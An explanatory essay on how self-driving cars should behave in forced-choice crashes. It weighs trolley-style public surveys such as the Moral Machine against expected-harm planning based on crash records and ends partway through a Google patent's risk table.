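# How self-driving cars should act when every option risks harm: moral surveys and crash data

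## Forced choices on the road and the terms needed to discuss them

A self-driving car's driving system is the software and sensors that drive it without a human. The system can usually keep everyone safe by slowing down or keeping its distance. Occasionally no safe action remains, and the car's response depends on choices its makers wrote into the software long before the journey. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about how to make those choices and what evidence should guide them.

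A car is travelling at 90 km/h on a two-lane country road when a deer steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a ditch runs along the right side of the road. Hard braking on dry asphalt, at about 7 metres per second squared, would take about 45 metres to stop the car, so even if it brakes at once and stays in its lane, it reaches the deer at roughly 50 km/h. Steering left risks a head-on collision with the people in the other car, and steering right risks the ditch and perhaps a rollover. This is a forced-choice event, a driving situation in which every available action carries a real risk of harm to someone or something.

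Better sensors make such events rarer, but even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety while unpredictable drivers, pedestrians and wildlife share the road. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, took from robotics the idea of an inevitable collision state, a position from which every possible future path ends in a collision. A car is in this state if it is boxed in by traffic at a red light while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

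Self-driving cars have already killed animals. Landymore (2026) reported in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* that an Avride self-driving car killed a duck near a lake in Austin, Texas, and that a Waymo robotaxi killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025. Neither incident was clearly a forced choice. A witness said the Avride car never slowed, which is at least as consistent with a failure to detect the duck as with a choice to hit it rather than risk another harm.

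### How a driving system picks a path

Designs differ between companies, but a typical driving system repeats one cycle many times a second. Software detects objects in the sensor data, classifies each with a level of confidence, and predicts where it will go. A planner then generates candidate paths, scores them, and sends the best one to the brakes and steering. In an example from Goodall (2016), *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the system is 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. Whether the car should change lanes depends on those numbers and on how bad each possible collision would be, which sensors can't measure.

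Ethics enters in how a planner scores candidate paths. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an openly published planner that computes a risk for every road user on every path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. The planner uses a path above a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better exists. Among valid paths, it adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost progress, and chooses the path with the lowest total. If no valid path remains, as in the deer case, it ignores comfort and progress and chooses by risk alone. It repeats this procedure at every time step.

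Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate rises with the change in speed that a collision would cause, which depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties and the angle between them. They fitted it to US crash reports, with one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property. A collision that harms no human scores 0, so the death of a deer scores 0 whether or not the designers ever discussed deer.

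Other planners weigh risks differently. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) describes a safety cost that adds the risk to the car itself, the risk to other vehicles and the harm from hitting the edge of the road, so leaving the road raises the total. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) sets out three versions of the risk term. An egoistic planner counts only the risk that others pose to the car, an altruistic one counts only the risk that the car poses to others, and a collective one averages the two. With the egoistic version, the choice between the ditch and the oncoming car depends only on which is worse for the car's own passengers.

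A Google patent that Goodall reproduces ranks harms numerically. In its example, a car has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and the planner evaluates a move into the left lane. The patent assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to colliding with an oncoming vehicle, and 10 to losing the camera's current view. The planner multiplies each magnitude by its probability, so a 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as 1 point, the same as a 10% chance of losing the camera view. Goodall cautions that these figures are only examples, but any planner of this kind needs some figures, and a default value ranks harms as much as one that a committee has debated.

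In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) considered self-driving cars that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers still have to specify in advance what earns the reward. Roff argued that if they do not already know which outcome is right, they cannot work it out from the mathematics.

### The trolley problem and its transfer to cars

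Public discussion of these rankings usually starts from a thought experiment. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced a case about a runaway tram in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave it its best-known form in 1985. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a companion case, the bystander stands on a bridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but Roff noted that most philosophers accept throwing the switch, while most lay people reject the push.

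Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of explaining that difference. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, complains that many writers on cars miss this and treat the "problem" as what to do in a single case. Philosophers use trolley cases more like laboratory experiments, changing one detail at a time to see which ones change people's judgement. If people who refuse to push the man would pull a lever that drops him through a trapdoor, then physical contact or closeness to the victim may be what troubles them. Philosophers also use such cases to test whether a principle has unwelcome results. For example, if a car that always minimises total harm has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, which suggests, as Goodall put it, that the principle is too simple or that the car should ignore helmets.

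Writers who apply the trolley case to cars replace the trolley with the car and the bystander with its software. This changes the moral situation, because a bystander decides on the spot, while programmers write a car's crash logic months or years before anyone needs it, with time to reflect and consult. They also write it for every car that runs the software, so they are setting a policy. Across a whole fleet, leaving pedestrians slightly less room means more injured pedestrians, even though the choice hardly looks like a moral question on any one trip.

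Trolley cases also specify the outcome of each option, such as one death or five, whereas a driving system can only forecast outcomes. Goodall imagined an oncoming bus veering into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which will probably cause a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, with a small chance of escaping unharmed and a large chance of a glancing collision worse than the head-on one. Roff describes the car as making a sequence of decisions as new observations arrive, rather than a single choice, so a car that has begun braking for a deer can still change its path if the deer moves.

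### Expected harm

A planner that works with forecasts needs some way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. The usual measure is expected harm: the sum, over all the possible outcomes of an action, of each outcome's probability times its severity. In symbols, close to those that Goodall used,

$$H(a) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid a)\, s(x)$$

where *a* is the action, *x* runs over its possible outcomes, *P(x | a)* is the probability of an outcome if the car takes that action, and *s(x)* is the severity of the outcome.

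Suppose, for illustration, that steering towards the ditch has a 90% chance of missing everything, with severity 0, and a 10% chance of a rollover, with severity 50. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. Another action that is certain to do harm of severity 5 has the same expected harm, even though steering usually hurts nobody. If the designers rate a rollover at 25 instead of 50, the expected harm of steering falls to 2.5, making it the better option although nothing about the road has changed.

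For Goodall, the technical difficulty is working out the possible paths, outcomes and probabilities, and the moral difficulty is the severity function, which has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. Crash records mostly help estimate the probabilities. They can also show the injuries and repair costs that result from a given kind of crash, but not how much an injury should count against a repair bill or an animal's life.

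### What crash records count and miss

Actuarial evidence means frequencies and costs of harm taken from crash records, injury records and insurance claims. Most of it starts with a police report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, samples about 50,000 of these reports each year from more than 6 million. Its staff add nothing that the officer did not record, according to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026). Police never learn of many other crashes, most of which involve only minor damage.

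NHTSA keeps a full census of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). It covers every crash on a public road in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico that involved a motor vehicle and killed someone within 30 days. *Quick Facts 2024*, NHTSA's annual summary, reports 36,297 fatal crashes and 39,254 deaths for 2024, compared with 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 2.42 million people injured. FARS therefore includes about 0.6% of police-reported crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that FARS omits 800 to 1,000 deaths a year that occur after the 30-day limit and 900 to 1,900 that happen off public roads, in places such as car parks and driveways.

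For in-depth studies, investigators examine crashes individually instead of relying on the officer's form alone. NHTSA has several such programmes, including the Crash Investigation Sampling System. It also once ran a national survey of what happened just before impact, which NHTSA's *NMVCCS Analytical User's Manual* documents. Such studies are better sources on whether and when a driver braked or steered, but they cover far fewer crashes, so rare combinations of events may hardly appear in them.

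Insurance claims record many minor collisions that police never see, including animal strikes. They miss damage that is uninsured or that the owner does not claim for, and repair claims contain little information about injuries. US insurers generally pay for hitting a deer under "comprehensive" cover and for hitting a tree under "collision" cover, so when a driver swerves round a deer and hits a tree, the crash is not counted as an animal claim.

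Police and fatal-crash files have a similar problem, which involves two coding terms. NHTSA's *Glossary* (2025) defines the first harmful event as the first event in a crash that causes injury or property damage. The most harmful event is the one judged to have done the most harm to a particular vehicle or its occupants, and it may come later. If a car hits a deer, runs off the road and strikes a tree, killing the driver, the first harmful event is "live animal" and the most harmful event is "tree". Hitting the tree is a follow-on impact, which means a later impact in the same crash.

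If the driver instead swerves, misses the deer and hits the same tree, the tree is both the first and the most harmful event. The deer can still be recorded in a separate field for what the driver manoeuvred to avoid, but the officer may never learn of it if it ran off and the driver died alone. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025) describes the harmful-event codes as judgement calls that analysts make from the police report. For the 2023 data, NHTSA condensed its crash types and removed the category for avoiding a vehicle, pedestrian or animal, which complicates comparisons with earlier years.

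A secondary crash, meaning a separate crash caused by an earlier crash or manoeuvre, is even harder to trace. If two cars further back collide because traffic ahead has stopped for the deer, their collision gets its own record, which may not mention the animal. These sources also leave out drivers who drove on after a successful evasive manoeuvre (hard braking, steering or both, to avoid or soften a collision). Crash files are therefore much better evidence of how badly swerving can end than of how often it ends badly.

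### Three proposals

Some would base the car's response on moral preference elicitation, which means any method of finding out what people think ought to be done by asking them to judge or choose. This typically involves trolley-style surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment, which ask who should be spared in an imagined crash whose outcomes are certain. Others would use actuarial evidence to estimate the expected harm of each available action and choose the action with the lowest. Others would fix the response in advance with a rule, such as braking in a straight line. Lawlor defends a rule of this kind for cases where swerving would put other people at risk.

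## The case for asking the public

One argument for surveying the public is that self-driving cars put people at risk who never agreed to it. A cyclist or an oncoming driver didn't buy the car or agree to its software, yet the weights in its planner help determine how much room it leaves them and whom it hits if something goes wrong. The engineers who choose those weights know about brakes and sensors, but nobody elected them to rank one person's safety against another's. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues make a similar point about ethicists, arguing that even if they agreed on an answer, it would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed away from the cars.

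The case for asking the public rests on safety as well as democracy. If self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers do, each year of delay means more deaths. A rule for rare dilemmas could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents if it puts enough people off self-driving cars and they keep driving ordinary ones. Designers who accept this have reason to find out what the public will tolerate, even where they think the public is mistaken.

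A parliament or a citizens' assembly could also supply a mandate, so neither argument is enough to justify questionnaires about imagined crashes in particular. Surveys do have a practical advantage, because they produce numbers. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that philosophers and lawyers rarely make recommendations in a form that an engineer could program. They want social scientists to act as go-betweens by quantifying what people expect of the cars.

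### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the main evidence that the wrong rule could delay safer cars. Between June and November 2015, the researchers ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, each recruited for 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks. In the central scenario, a car could either kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

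Respondents mostly wanted the car to swerve if that would save enough people. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but were less keen to own one. In the third survey (259 people), respondents rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale even when they imagined a relative in the car with them. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth (267 people), respondents divided 100 points among different kinds of crash software.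 Software that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in respondents' own.

In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person does best by riding in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else rides in cars that would sacrifice theirs. Regulation is the usual remedy, but here it might slow the adoption of self-driving cars so much that more people would die than the law could save.

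There is reason to doubt that prediction. In 2015 nobody could buy a fully self-driving car, and respondents gave their figures just after imagining one killing them. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a new issue and may not last. Companies such as Waymo also sell rides rather than cars, so their passengers don't choose the crash software.

In the surveys, the same people gave one answer about what is moral and another about what they would pay for. This is a harder problem for anyone who wants to program cars to follow the public's wishes, because someone has to choose which answer the car should follow, and more survey data can't settle the choice.

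### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 the same three researchers and a larger team put the Moral Machine online. The site is a game whose players could share their results with friends. The press covered it, and it spread far beyond what the team had expected. The team did not draw a sample of participants. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by about 2.3 million people according to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024).

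Each screen shows a self-driving car, typically with failed brakes, and two possible outcomes. One group of one to five characters dies if the car stays on course, and another group dies if it swerves. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. The 20 possible characters include babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, a dog and a cat. Players can't choose to slow the car down, because the team wanted them to face a hard choice.

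A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. In these twelve, the software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

This mixing allowed the researchers to separate the effect of each attribute, using a technique called conjoint analysis. For species, they compared how often players spared each side when humans were on one side and pets on the other:

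$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{humans}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{pets})$$

They averaged this difference over all the combinations of the other attributes. The humans are jaywalking in some dilemmas and crossing legally in others, and sometimes the car has to swerve to save them, so averaging cancels out these influences. The result, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.58 for species. Since the car has to kill one group or the other, players must have spared the humans about 79% of the time and the pets about 21%.

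Paulo and colleagues list all nine effects:

| Players tended to spare | Rather than | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Large people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
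| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| The group that lives if the car stays on course | The group that lives if it swerves | 0.06 |

Some players behind the 21% average for pets may have been following a different rule, such as never swerving, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of players value a pet's life above a person's. An average effect near zero can come from players being generally indifferent or from two large groups with opposite preferences cancelling each other out. The team also ranked single characters by how often players spared them. Babies, children and pregnant women came first, a dog ranked just above a criminal, and a cat came last.

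Of the players, 492,921 also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Preferences differed more between countries. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put each country's nine effects on a common scale and grouped similar countries into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some places with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, so even the largest of the nine effects varies in strength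 between countries. Players in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

### From answers to a voting rule

Noothigattu and colleagues, who included members of the Moral Machine team, used answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could choose for a self-driving car. *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) quotes their summary, which says that the system learns a model of society's preferences and combines those preferences to select an option when a particular dilemma arises.

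The researchers first collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They then fit a separate model to each person's choices, which scores any outcome based on its features, such as how many people die and whether they were crossing legally. Next they average all these models into one. When a car faces a dilemma, even one that nobody was surveyed about, its software uses the averaged model to predict how the whole population would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

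Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so the choice of rule could decide who dies. Noothigattu and colleagues addressed this problem using a property called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. In their model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others, and several standard voting rules always pick such an option.

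Under this scheme, nobody has to write out a ranking of victims, but designers still decide who counts as a voter, which features the models may use, and whether every voter's model gets equal weight in the average.

### Who answered, and what they could choose

People chose whether to take part in the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars, so its players may not represent the wider public. Awad and colleagues accept this, but reply that testing nine attributes on representative samples in hundreds of countries would be nearly impossible, and that their results fit what other researchers know about cultural differences. For instance, countries that differ more from the United States on the World Values Survey also tend to differ more from it in their players' choices (a correlation of 0.49). They add that their sample probably resembles the tech-savvy people who will use self-driving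 cars first, but they warn policymakers not to treat it as definitive.

That reply suits the argument about delay better than the one about mandate. Early adopters are the right people to ask about who will ride in the cars, but if the reason for asking is that everyone else on the road shares the risk, the survey should include those people too.

Other critics object to the two-option format. The psychologists Bigman and Gray suspected that it had created some of the preferences the team measured. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the US and UK how engineers should program the cars. With two options, 96.1% would save children over the elderly. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 77.3% chose it and 22.2% chose to save the children. Support for saving more lives also fell, from 99.6% to 60.0%.

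The third option was the only one that did not mention killing, so some people may have thought it meant nobody would die. Bigman and Gray reworded it for a second study with 843 Americans. In that study, 61.1% chose to treat young and old equally, but only 17.9% chose equal treatment over saving more lives. The preference for saving more people therefore largely remains when people are given a third option, unlike the preference for saving younger people.

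The Moral Machine team answered with unpublished data from 585,531 players, who could adjust sliders summarising their preferences. Players could move a slider to the neutral middle, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues doubt that this is the same test, because people who have just made 13 choices may not want to contradict themselves.

They also note that "equal" is ambiguous. It could mean ignoring personal traits or tossing a coin, which would kill the larger group about half the time. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) address this ambiguity in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They define impartiality by what a car should ignore, so the car still needs a second rule for choosing what to do. They gave respondents dilemmas about age, status and gender, with an impartial third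 option that used random choice, alternation or inaction. Respondents mainly preferred impartiality and found inaction the most attractive way to achieve it. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, staying on course had the weakest effect of the nine attributes.

Furey and Hill argue that the Moral Machine shows players only dilemmas that make saving the most lives look right, and never ones like pushing a large man off a bridge, where most people refuse. They hold the project largely responsible for the supposed conflict between moral cars and cars that people will buy, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that conflict in 2015, before the Moral Machine existed. Furey and Hill also say that the project did not control for the order of the dilemmas, but according to Awad and colleagues the software varied the order from session to session. A smaller complaint, about an ambiguous figure in the game,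 is more convincing. Some of Furey and Hill's relatives took the figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient, and they chose differently as a result. Players could click for a written description but did not have to.

### What the answers leave out

In the Moral Machine, the car always knows who is in front of it and who will die. The team called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In their 2020 article, they defend simple scenarios as a kind of controlled experiment. They say a realistic crash would involve so many factors at once that people's answers would apply to little beyond that crash.

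The defence depends on people judging a risk of death by the same principles as a certain death. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) had already doubted that trolley-type answers carry over in this way, because people may reason about such unusual dilemmas differently from how they handle moral situations more generally. Paulo and colleagues mention the partial answer that a stable difference between reactions to two similar cases can be informative even if neither reaction is on its own. Such a difference helps to show that a feature matters to people, but not how much it should matter when the car has a 3% chance of hitting someone.

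The scenarios also assume that the car knows who the characters are, but a camera cannot tell a doctor from a burglar. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques argues that the labels would be useless even if it could, since neither a job nor a criminal record shows what someone contributes to the world. Players who must choose between a "large" woman and a "fit" man with no other information have little to draw on except bias. This is a strong objection to using the results on status and fitness, but a weaker one to using the two largest effects, because driving systems already try to distinguish people from animals and to count them.

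Even if sensors were perfect and everyone agreed that a human life matters more than a dog's, a planner that minimises expected harm would still need a measure of how much more. One player might think a human death is ten times as bad as a dog's, and another might think it is a million times as bad. Both would spare the human every time, so their clicks would be identical. But if a car were certain to kill a dog unless it put a pedestrian at risk, it should accept up to a 10% risk of killing the pedestrian on the first player's values, and no more than one in a million on the second's. The figure of 0.58 cannot distinguish these players because it measures how often players prefer humans, not how strongly. The voting system produces numerical scores, but it infers them from how consistently people choose one outcome over another, so they have the same limitation.

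Researchers can ask better questions by varying the number of lives at stake, as Bonnefon and colleagues did in their second survey, or by letting people trade one risk against another, as Krügel and Uhl later did. Neither group asked about animals, so their results don't show how much people value a deer's life relative to a person's.

### From what people prefer to what cars should do

Even a perfect survey would only show what people want, which may not be right. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Paulo and colleagues discuss, compared the project to settling whether the Earth is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Harris thinks public morality develops through history, literature, law and long argument, and that quick clicks in a game can't replace them. Jaques finds several of the results repugnant, including the preference for sparing the rich over the homeless.

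Paulo and colleagues reply that both majorities and philosophers can be wrong. They cite research that found no evidence that professional philosophers' intuitions are less affected than other people's by the order or wording of a question. They also argue that public preferences may properly shape new laws in a democracy as long as those laws respect constitutional rights. Harris's argument therefore shows that a majority's preference isn't enough to make a rule right, but not that lawmakers should ignore that preference.

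The Moral Machine team claims less for surveys than its critics often suppose. In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. Surveys can break a tie when experts disagree. When experts decide against public opinion, as Germany's ethics commission did by rejecting any distinction by age, they can learn from a survey that they will have to explain their decision. The team says the game's answers are not enough on their own to program cars.

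Furey and Hill are not convinced, and they point to the voting system, whose designers wrote that it could arguably make credible decisions in ethical dilemmas. They are right that the data have had two uses. The answers need only be roughly representative to predict where people will resist a policy. They would also have to be well-informed, sensitive to risk and morally defensible to serve as the car's values, and the objections above count heavily against that use.

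The team uses the "statistical trolley argument" to answer critics who say that real trolley cases are too rare to matter. When a self-driving car is between a truck and a cyclist, moving slightly towards the cyclist lowers the risk to the car's passenger and raises the risk to the cyclist. Across a fleet, billions of these small shifts determine how many passengers and how many cyclists die.

The 2020 article compares two programs for self-driving cars in a hypothetical case where conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both cut the total from 100 to 20, so an engineer who looks only at total deaths has no reason to prefer either. But B saves almost every passenger and hardly any cyclists. Choosing between them is a moral decision, and designers make it whenever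 they set the car's position in its lane, even if no car ever faces a trolley case.

Jaques agrees that the real choice is about policy, and rejects the Moral Machine for that reason. An answer that seems acceptable in a single crash may be terrible as a general rule. Jaques argues that if cars always spared children over old people, a supermarket car park would become dangerous for elderly people. If they always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. The car park example is exaggerated, since a car moving at car park speeds can nearly always stop, but the point about rules holds. Awad and colleagues partly concede this, saying that answers about single crashes do not solve the statistical problem and are only a starting point for studying it.

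### Surveys and simulators that include risk

In two experiments with 1,638 people, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) added the probability of a collision to the dilemma in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*. A pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car, which can either make an emergency stop in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, the 872 people in the first experiment learned that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car could not estimate it.

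More than 85% of respondents preferred to stay in the lane, and about 70% did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when that meant replacing a 20% risk with a 50% one. When both risks were 50%, respondents still judged staying more acceptable. Their preferences shifted considerably with the stated probabilities, but Meder and colleagues conclude that people see stopping in the lane as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise expected loss.

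In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. When the car had stayed in its lane, whether it collided made no difference to what they thought it should have done. When it had swerved without hitting anyone, about 40% preferred swerving, compared with fewer than 20% when it had swerved and hit someone. A company that expects people to judge its cars in hindsight therefore has a reason to program them to stay in lane, whatever the expected harm. These results may not apply to swerving around a deer on a country road, because swerving in these scenarios always endangered a person on the pavement. Respondents may have wanted to protect an uninvolved bystander rather than to keep the car in its lane for its own sake.

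Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested a scenario close to the statistical trolley. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and asked them to choose where it should drive by sliding it left or right through 99 positions. The closer the car came to one road user, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

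On average, people moved the car from the middle, away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash so that any crash would be less deadly. The shift was small, about two positions for each extra passenger when the other car held one person. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though that difference could be due to chance. Respondents who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car chose much the same positions as those who did not. In a follow-up with a little over 100 people, nearly all understood that the middle was safest for the passenger, so they seem to have accepted the extra risk knowingly.

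Krügel and Uhl infer from this that the social dilemma may be milder when people face risks instead of certain death. They may be right, but they asked where the car *should* drive, not which car people would buy. Bonnefon's respondents also endorsed self-sacrifice when asked what was moral, but were much less willing to buy such a car or to have the law require the sacrifice.

The study also shows how hard it is to ask the public about risk. Of the 4,104 people who began it, only 1,807 (44%) passed both comprehension checks, and the researchers excluded the rest. Excluding them makes the answers more meaningful but weakens the case that they represent everyone on the road.

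Another way to add realism is to put people in a driving simulator. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (2019), Pradhan, Jeong and Ross had 16 people drive a simulated route for 10 to 15 minutes. At the end, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's path, and the brakes stopped working. The driver could hit the truck, steer right into barriers, or steer left and probably hit the bus. Afterwards, each driver watched a video of the scene and said which response they thought was most ethical.

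Eleven of the 16 named a response that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it, and half of the drivers had not done what they later called most ethical. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.29). None of them described the event as an ethical choice, and some may not have noticed the bus. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about drivers' values, but it suggests that a driver's reflexes would be a poor source of values for a car. Awad and colleagues argue that self-driving cars have an advantage here, because designers can program them to do what people would want on reflection rather than what a frightened driver does in half a second.

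In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) of North Carolina State University proposed studying everyday traffic decisions rather than life-and-death ones. They wanted to vary the driver's character and intentions as well as the act and its consequences, on the grounds that people judge someone speeding to a hospital differently from someone fleeing a robbery. At that stage they had only run pilot tests to check that the scenarios were believable, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

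*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with low-stakes driving scenarios. In a statement from NC State (2025), Dubljević said that utilitarians, deontologists (who judge acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethicists had all reached the same conclusions, and that the technique therefore had great potential for training AI. This agreement is useful for ordinary driving, which involves most of the decisions a car makes. It is weaker evidence about forced-choice events. The three schools disagree most sharply over whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save others, and low-stakes cases seldom raise that question.

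The people who build and regulate self-driving cars are no more united than the public. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing the cars. The researchers described two cases to them. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either crash and kill its occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The researchers then added people or changed the ages of those involved to see what would change an expert's mind.

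Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake. Ten put the rules of the road first, and ten stressed responsibility, often arguing that passengers have accepted a risk that a pedestrian on the pavement has not. Five would have considered whether the potential victims were good people, and three insisted on always protecting the occupant. Thirteen kept their original answers in both cases, eight changed both, and eleven wavered without settling on a new view. Six would not really answer. One of them objected that "the car does not only have these two options" and wanted it to decide based on how it distributed risk. The interviews covered a small and mostly Western group, so the counts do not show how common each opinion is in the industry.

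## The case for estimating and minimising risk

One expert told Milford and colleagues that a car should decide based on how it distributes risk. Goodall had already proposed moving the discussion from trolley cases to risk in 2016. Because trolley cases are so easy to attack, Goodall worried that people who dismissed them would also dismiss every other ethical question about self-driving cars.

The proposed alternative is risk management, which comes from fields such as radiation protection and flood control, where engineers compare dangers by their expected harm. On this view, a car manages small risks all the time, and a forced-choice event is a moment when the risks are large. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. A trolley-style survey would offer two options, hitting the child or hitting the tunnel wall. A car that manages risk can also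 brake and swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, which gives the child the best chance of escaping.

Even with perfect sensors, a car would need to estimate risk. Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that a car that tried to rule out every possible collision would be constantly braking and swerving. For example, some drivers race up to a stationary queue and move into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until they move over, they look exactly like drivers about to cause a rear-end crash. The car has to estimate how likely a crash is and accept some of the risk. How much it accepts, and on whose behalf, is an ethical question even if nobody is harmed.

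Ordinary driving raises the same question. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists a video of a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking. Nobody in the video faces death, but the car has to weigh the cyclist's safety against the passenger's time and the law. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic law.

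### The sums in Google's patent

The Google patent that Goodall reproduces, about a car that might move left to see a traffic light hidden by a truck, sets out such a calculation in full:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle approaching in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
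| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses another sensor's current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

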